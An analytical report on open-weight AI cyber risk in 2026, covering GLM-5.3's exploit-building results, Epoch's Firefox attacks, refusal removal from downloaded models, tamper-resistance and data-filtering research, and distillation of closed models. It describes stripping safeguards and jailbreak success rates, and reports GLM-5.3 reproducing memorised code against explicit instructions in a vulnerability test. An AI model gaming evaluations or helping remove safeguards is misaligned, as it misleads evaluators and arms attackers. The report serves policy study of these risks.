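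On 29 September, Anthropic published the results of its own tests on ExploitBench, whose tasks come from the part of Google Chrome that executes JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time. The attempts probably weren't independent, since 410 is what ten tries at each of 41 tasks would give, and this makes the small gap even weaker evidence that the models differ.

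On the second test, an internal Anthropic benchmark, the model had to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 did so on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, Mythos Preview on 6, and the other open models on none (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). The difference between four and six successes is too small to rank the two models. The difference between four and zero is more informative, because GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 also failed every task.

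Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly equal to Mythos Preview, from April, on a benchmark where Z.ai's table shows it far behind an Anthropic model of the next generation. The two results are consistent, because GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model that was no longer the best. A success rate of 12% corresponds to about five of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models in July averaged 20. The testers may have counted attempts differently, but the gap is large.

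Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Ahmed notes, hopes to list on the stock market. It chose the comparison, and one of the two benchmarks is its own. It also had its April restriction to defend, and the arrival of a dangerous open model makes that restriction look wise. But Anthropic was also telling potential customers that a free download does nearly as well as a model it considered too risky to sell, which is unlikely to help its sales.

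Its researchers also worked with the model by hand. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two Chrome flaws that were already public. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Because the people in these sessions were security researchers, the results are a fair guide to what a state agency could do with the model, but show little about what a beginner could do.

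Building an exploit is only one step in an attack on an organisation, and GLM-5.3 is weaker at carrying out a whole attack. The AI security firm Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to get into a simulated network, move between machines and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model, but Reuters reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was eight months before GLM-5.3, so the lag may be much longer for multi-stage attacks than for exploit building. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months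 behind on cyber* also gives a longer lag than CAISI does.

In a separate test, Irregular's researchers hid vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what has been altered, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't necessarily skew the comparison. But scores on tests built from well-known open-source programs may exaggerate what any of these models can do against a private system.

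The testers agree most closely about GLM-5.3's safeguards. Using simple techniques, Anthropic got past them in 64% to 100% of its simulated attempts. None of those techniques worked against its own safeguarded Claude models. Irregular's researchers met no refusals on their offensive tasks. Both groups tested the model as Z.ai published it, unmodified.

### Six Firefox releases

In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether the model can attack software that people are using, which benchmarks don't show. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Firefox has about 200 million users. If a user of the current version just visited a prepared web page, the attacker could read files on that person's computer. The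 researchers ran all the tests offline.

The model worked largely by itself. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing for each attack cost about $1,000, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Ament and colleagues designed the set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would have struggled to pay for the preparation or know how to do it. An intelligence service could easily do both. Once a skilled group has done the preparation, it and anyone it shares the set-up with can attack the next version for about $1,000.

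Epoch spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have worked. Still, the failures are some evidence against the idea that GLM-5.3 can break into anything. Anthropic's two successes against Chrome don't contradict this. The ExploitBench tasks involve known flaws in one component, and the cheap exploit by GLM-5.3-Flash started from public information about flaws somebody else had found.

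The Firefox attacks relied on the patch gap, the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines. Attackers have long exploited this gap, but until recently doing so took considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model. The gap makes the value of Anthropic's head start harder to judge. Defenders found thousands of flaws, and with luck each leads to a fix, but fixes for open-source software are public before most users have them. Fixing a lot of software at once therefore also provides many hints about how to attack users who haven't updated. Anyone with a capable model can use those hints, and from the end of August that included anyone who could run GLM-5.3.

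The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues suggest shipping fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that is still slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

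Epoch's researchers used several companies' hosted versions of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai's own, and described the task as a security exercise. None of the providers refused or intervened, although a hosted service can filter and monitor requests, and Z.ai had said that its protections could distinguish harmful activity from authorised testing. The task was in fact a security exercise, but a real attacker's requests would have looked the same apart from that description.

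Epoch doesn't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and evidence from one browser with a public code base isn't enough to tell.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the predictions made in April about the harm that would follow if a model like Mythos Preview became widely available. Anthropic warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would have exploits for essentially all software and that there would be chaos. At the end of that month, Chmura made a more specific forecast that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws in common software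 over the following months, raising the risk of large data breaches and service disruptions.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought GLM-5.3 had tested such warnings. A little over a month after its weights came out, he argued that the model had crossed the Mythos threshold and that there was little public evidence of any great change. He also claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of what was already happening.

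This inference has two problems. A month is a short time to see harm, because attackers have to learn to use a new model and victims often notice a break-in long after it happens. The comparison with April is also inexact, because by the end of August selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months. If an open Mythos had appeared on 7 April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. A quiet September could therefore mean that the ability was never very dangerous, or that the defenders' head start worked.

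Software makers and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in the second half of October, a month people soon called "Black October". The vulnerabilities included one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their code. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert gives the Binance case little weight, since thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before such models existed.

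On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by the earlier article but was nervous about it, and that he was no cyber expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also wrote that he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still rejected the language of disaster. He cited Epoch's Firefox attack as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker, who has to set up the web page, get victims to visit it, and then do something profitable with the stolen files. He thought the chaos had so far affected only the people who run large digital products, though he allowed that this could change.

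Part of the disagreement is about what "disaster" meant. People can say that it hasn't happened if they took the word to mean that power grids and hospitals would stop working, or that it has begun if they took it to mean a long and costly run of emergency repairs. Most of the forecasters in April didn't name a quantity that anyone could check later, such as the number of serious breaches in a year.

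It is also unclear whether open-weight models had much to do with October's wave of disclosures, although it came seven or eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3. A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it so that the maker could repair it. Glasswing's partners were doing this with a closed model, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Lambert's best guess was that more people and resources had gone into repairing software behind the scenes. That would produce a wave of disclosures even if no criminal had downloaded GLM-5.3, which defenders can download too.

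There is even less evidence about the attacks than about the disclosures. Developers have no records of what downloaded copies of their models do on private hardware. Investigators may be able to infer from the speed or style of an attack that a model helped, but they will have trouble telling which one. One would expect roughly this little evidence whether open-weight models caused part of the damage in October or none of it.

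A July essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that most criminal hacking doesn't depend on any single difficult task, that attackers could gain more from a private assistant that helps with many ordinary ones, and that GLM-5.2 was already good enough for that. If this is right, the harm from open-weight models began before August and has grown gradually, and no single release will stand out in the statistics.

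As of December 2026, the cause of the October wave and the supply of stronger open models are both still uncertain. When Epoch published its experiment, Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early benchmark results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. But Moonshot is one of the firms that have cut back their latest models' offensive cyber abilities. Z.ai can't do the same to the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in one month, although many will be repeat or automated. The full model has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes even in a compact format, so running it privately requires a powerful server.

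## Removing the safeguards of downloaded models

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen the model's safeguards. Kumari reports that within days of the release, several developers had put out altered copies that rarely refuse a request. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version like this.

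### Ten minutes and no expertise

In May 2026, reporters at the *Financial Times* removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a Meta model, in less than ten minutes, using a free program that anyone can download and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered dangerous questions that the original had refused, according to their report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

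The researchers who had earlier reversed the safety training of Llama 2 for under $200 needed to know how to train a model, but the reporters only needed to run somebody else's program. People who can't do that can download a copy of a model with the safeguards already removed. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards used to take a more informed and persistent person.

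The program's author counted more than 3,500 altered models that people had made with it since its release in 2025, and 13 million downloads of those models. The number of people downloading them must be much smaller, because one person can download many models and automated systems download them too. He also said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual search term for versions that don't refuse requests. That figure includes models made with other tools, and probably many variants of the same model.

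Neither count measures how many users want to do harm. People who defend computer networks often need a model to do things that look like an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attempted break-in. The code-sharing site GitHub doesn't ban code just because someone could use it to develop malware, and told the *Financial Times* that such code has educational value. Google called the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models. A government that wants to remove a model's refusals therefore doesn't need a secret supplier.

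Larger models take more computing. Anthropic made its own altered copy of GLM-5.3 to see what an attacker could do with one. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 AI-chip hours, or roughly $4,400, and that Anthropic thought an experienced team could do it in 600 hours for $1,200. On a server with eight chips, 2,200 hours of chip time takes about eleven and a half days, and 600 hours takes about three. Ahmed writes that the 2,200 hours were for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. If he is right, the full model might cost about twice as much, since it has a little over twice as many parameters.

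Removing refusals from a leading open model now costs more than it did in the Llama 2 experiment, mainly because the models are larger. The cost per parameter is roughly the same, and the work takes much less skill.

Anthropic's altered copy refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, depending on the test, while the original refused more than 90%. The copy complied with all the simulated attacks, whereas the best trick for getting the original to comply worked in 92% of cases. The copy also did about as well as the original on science questions. That doesn't show whether it was still as good at building exploits, but it fits other researchers' findings that models lose little ability when their refusals are removed.

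### Refusals and skills

Making a model stop refusing lets its holder use the abilities the model already has. Adding a dangerous skill the model lacks is a separate and much harder task, and accounts of "stripped" models often confuse the two.

OpenAI measured both in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before anyone else had the chance. With little adjustment, they reduced its refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its score on a general science benchmark.

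They imagined that an attacker trying to add skills would have technical expertise, good software for further training, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. Many state agencies would fit this description.

In biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialised data, some of it built with outside experts. It improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and beat it by only one point on the other. It also remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model with web access.

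Training in cyber skills helped even less. The researchers used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the gain on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals don't explain the results. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. More hacking practice did not fix these general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks.

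Repeated tries could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. A well-funded team could pay for that many tries if it was using its own machines to search public code for flaws. But so many failures on somebody else's live network would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. This conclusion suited OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also concede that their training data was small, that their tools were simple, and that further pre-training might have added more. These limitations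 would make the model's maximum capability higher than they found. But they had OpenAI's own training methods, which few governments could match.

The closest thing to a repeat of the cyber experiment on a 2026 model is Z.ai's upgrade from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Z.ai achieved this through further training alone, with more computing and a wider range of tasks and practice environments, according to The Geek's *Китайская Z.ai открыла веса мощной ИИ-модели GLM-5.3*. The model's score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests whether a model can complete long tasks on a computer, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Further training thus improved the kind of general ability that gpt-oss lacked, and the model's ability to build exploits rose sharply with it.

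Z.ai is one of the strongest open-weight developers in the world, so its success doesn't show that a defence ministry could do the same for a few million dollars. Adding a skill to a model still takes data, experts and computing power, and governments differ greatly in how much of each they have. But with each new release, governments have less to add themselves. In August 2025, a government that wanted a model able to build exploits would have faced a difficult research project, and a year later it could download one.

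### What developers can do before release

A developer can't change a model that other people have downloaded, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights at release. One approach is to train the model to resist later attempts to remove its refusals. Another is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

The first approach has done badly in independent tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 attempts to find the best settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of a small Llama model that other researchers had hardened. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. The researchers scored how fully and convincingly each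 model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

These 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.3's size. But Anthropic removed most of the refusals from both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, each of which is one small update of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last several hundred steps. The inventors presumably tried fewer or weaker attacks than a determined opponent would.

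Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data protects a model for longer than adding safety training afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with most of the text about dangerous biology removed. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The version that used a second program to check suspicious documents increased the computation needed by less than 1%. The filtered models were as good as the others at unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing biology, the protection withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best models that relied on later safety training.

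To judge what that would mean against a state, it helps to work out what the attack cost. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

A modern AI chip running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about nine hours, for less than $20 at the $2 an hour that Anthropic's figures imply. So filtering, the most durable protection in these studies, has survived a very cheap attack. The relevant text is harder to get than the computing, and a larger model would cost more to retrain. But the experiment can't show how well filtering would hold up against a government that spends a million dollars and employs biologists.

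O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. Other defences helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. They saw no clear difference in biology. A model can presumably learn most of a subject from half of the usual texts, so this is little evidence about what happens when a developer removes nearly all of them. Ethayarajh has a different objection to filtering, that a model without dangerous knowledge may fail to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

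Filtering is even harder for cyber than for biology. O'Brien's team could remove documents containing two or more terms from a list and still have a good general model, because few customers need to know how to enhance a virus. But programming is one of the main things developers sell. A model that writes and repairs software has to understand how software fails, and writing an exploit takes much of the same understanding. A developer could leave out texts purely about attacks, but GLM-5.3's progress suggests that much of the skill would come back through general training. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article on the German site KIberblick, notes that Z.ai reported the largest gains in the later stages of building an attack.

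Weakened cyber skills are also easier to restore, because software can grade the model's practice attempts. A capable team might therefore be able to restore the reduced cyber abilities of Tencent's and Moonshot's latest models.

### The hardware a government needs

Refusals are no obstacle to a government that can run a large open-weight model. The government is limited by what the model can do and by its own hardware.

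At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights need 753 gigabytes of fast memory. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill more than five of them. A standard server holds eight, with 1,128 gigabytes between them, which leaves about 375 for the text that the model is working on. Ahmed gives a rental price of $3.79 an hour for each chip, or about $30 for all eight. Buying such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The same arithmetic gives the following for other models:

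| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Eight-chip servers | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 1, with most of its memory free | about $730 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 1 | about $730 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 3 | about $2,200 |

A user who accepts lower quality can shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, or little more than two bits per parameter. That would fit on two of these chips. Another article titled *GLM-5.3*, on the Italian site noze, counted 74,544 downloads of one set of compressed copies by 2 September, five days after the weights were released.

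One server is also fast enough for several people at once. GLM-5, the first model in this series, uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, according to Machine Herald (2026). If GLM-5.3 does the same, producing 100 tokens a second for one user requires reading about 4 terabytes from memory every second. Eight H200s can read roughly 38 terabytes a second.

Ahmed calculates that producing 100 million tokens on such a server would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, and suggests that the expense may be the biggest hurdle for would-be attackers. But he assumes that the server writes only one stream of text, at 100 tokens a second. AISI estimated that a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at advertised prices. Commercial hosts can charge so little because they serve many requests together, and probably also because the model reads much of the text in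 these runs rather than writing it, and reading is quicker. A government's costs would fall between the two figures, and closer to AISI's if it keeps the server busy.

Renting hardware is the quickest way to start, but its owner could cut off access or notice what the customer is doing. A government that wants no outside monitoring has to own the machines. They don't need American chips, since noze reports that Z.ai published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend processors from the first day.

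Almost any national government could afford one or a few servers. That is enough for a small team of analysts, or for an intelligence service that wants to search selected programs for flaws. Cost becomes a serious constraint for a government that wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once, because it needs a data centre and a steady supply of chips.

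## Copying closed models: Kimi K3, distillation and theft

Governments can download only the models that developers publish, and the most capable models of 2026 are closed. Someone can copy a closed model's abilities without its developer's consent by stealing its weights or by distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Chinese companies distil American models on a huge scale and then publish many of their own models, so a government can get abilities copied from closed models without distilling anything itself.

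### What a copy inherits

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from building competing models this way, so Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee that the practice was a breach of contract.

A model can learn skills from another model's answers. For example, training on good solutions to programming problems helps it solve similar problems. This training doesn't copy most of the original model's safeguards, because filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers. The copy could learn to refuse requests if the training data included refusals, but a company collecting that data wants useful work and has no reason to keep the refusals.

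The copy therefore has whatever safeguards its own maker adds. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections removed. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns more cautiously that copying can reproduce core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The Forum's wording fits the facts better, because GLM-5.3, whose maker Anthropic accuses of distillation, refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests until somebody altered it.

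A developer can't keep a dangerous skill from being copied just by making its model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, says that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also work for attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. Both companies want governments to act against distillation, and neither has published enough detail for others to check the result. But the result fits what happened with GLM-5.3, which got better at building exploits as it got better at completing long tasks in general.

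*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists four things a stronger model can do for a follower: write new training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data, and grade the follower's attempts at difficult problems. Grading is useful when an ordinary program can't check the work. For example, only a capable model can judge whether someone has converted a large body of code to another language without breaking anything.

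The follower still needs a strong base model, because a weak one can imitate the look of a good answer without working one out. It also needs computing power, although distillation reduces the amount because American chips produce the data. Finally, it needs to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. A stronger model can set and grade the problems, but the follower's model has to attempt them using the follower's chips.

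A small amount of distillation is cheap. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. At $25 per million tokens, the price Anthropic has charged for Claude Opus 4.6's output, that much text would cost $160,000. Academic groups manage with far less. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, an account of a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples and used them to train a downloaded Qwen model. Many governments could afford something similar, but few would gain much over downloading GLM-5.3, which already benefits from whatever its developer distilled.

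### The case against Moonshot

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and that month denied creating it by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said Moonshot had taken significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3, and from OpenAI's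 GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2.

Two days later Anthropic published its own, much more detailed figures. The daily averages here assume that the traffic was spread over the whole period.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
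| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three companies combined. The totals are much higher now, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a resale service to collect such records.

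According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and was using what looked like a Chinese model to analyse camera footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, two states that thought they were avoiding American monitoring were sending sensitive material to an American company. An intelligence service has good reason to run its own copy of a model, even when the provider is in its own country.

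OpenAI complained of a campaign in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its final answer. The campaign began at low volume on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but did not know whether everyone involved was working together. It did not say how many attempts succeeded.

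Some reporters connected this campaign to K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to develop K3. But the large spikes came eight days after Moonshot unveiled K3, so most of that material came too late to train it. If Moonshot's people were behind the spikes, they were more likely collecting data for a later model. The campaign makes earlier distillation more plausible, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

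Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the AI safety programme MATS and the security company Snyk have also found independent evidence. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that they put 90 questions to several open-weight models, gave each model the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning, and compared how it continued. For certain prompts, K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude, so open models don't all reason alike by default.

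The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot could have picked up the style from bought transcripts or from another developer's distilled model. A DeepSeek model showed no similarity to Claude, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't distill Claude. The paper is dated 10 August, so the researchers were probably testing a model that DeepSeek had finished before the July exchanges Anthropic describes.

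unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the accusations groundless and a smear. Chinese officials were less dismissive in a private meeting in Chengdu in July. According to Mediafax, they told American officials that distillation was an ordinary technique and that they were willing to act on proven theft. In January the Chinese government published a programme that explicitly supports distillation in industry, though it does not ask companies to use American models.

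### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development, rather than a supplement to it. But scale shows only that the companies consider distillation worth the effort, not that it is central to their development.

The agencies' evidence about DeepSeek contains a clear error. They name twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, which is too late for it to have helped train R1 and is also outside the agencies' date range.

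A charitable explanation is that the agencies grouped several versions of DeepSeek's models together. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept publishing new versions of V3 for the rest of that year, so some of the later models on the list could have contributed to those versions. The list would then be a careless record of real distillation, but it still wouldn't show how DeepSeek first built R1, the model that made it famous. The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs.

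The claim about Fable 5 and K3 could be true, but it shouldn't be relied on heavily. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and the US export order of 12 June took the model offline for everyone for part of that time. That is too little time to collect data and pre-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on it, though a late round of fine-tuning would be feasible. Lambert has estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At that rate, 300,000 relayed requests would contain 3 to 7.5 billion tokens, about as much as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

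Anthropic, however, doesn't report that Moonshot used Fable. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, Anthropic's cheaper line, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The case it describes is Z.ai's. The agencies may have other intelligence, and Anthropic may not see requests that reach Claude through a cloud company. But Anthropic had good reason to publicise an attack on Fable if it had found one.

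How much a company distills also seems to be a poor guide to how good its models are. Anthropic counted more than 40 times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Z.ai, yet Z.ai built the strongest open-weight cyber model of the summer. The comparison is rough, because the counts cover different periods and only one American developer, but it suggests that a model's quality doesn't depend mainly on distilled data.

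Anthropic's restricted models provide a better test. The company has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Z.ai still matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months. It may have learned from other American models, but it didn't need to copy Mythos Preview to catch up with it.

However, Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai ran a campaign specifically to copy American models' cyber skills. It first tried Fable 5, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American developer's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training, but some of the training material probably came from American models. A defence ministry that wanted to do the same in secret would need either a similar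 source or very good security researchers to write the material.

CNAS makes the best case that distillation matters a great deal. Chinese developers are short of computing power because of US export controls, and China has few companies that supply the kind of expert-written training data and practice tasks that American developers buy. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". The companies are also well funded, competent and in fierce competition, so it would be surprising if they put this much effort into something that didn't work. This is a convincing argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much, because a company would also go to a lot of trouble to save two months.

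CNAS also explains that nobody can give a precise figure because a clean measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing test results doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers distilled the skills that are easiest to extract or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

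Distillation is also common outside China. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls it an industry-standard technique and notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. He helps build the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, which learn from both open and closed models. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered that AI companies generally do it. Access to leading models' answers is not enough to reach the frontier, since far more companies would otherwise be near it.

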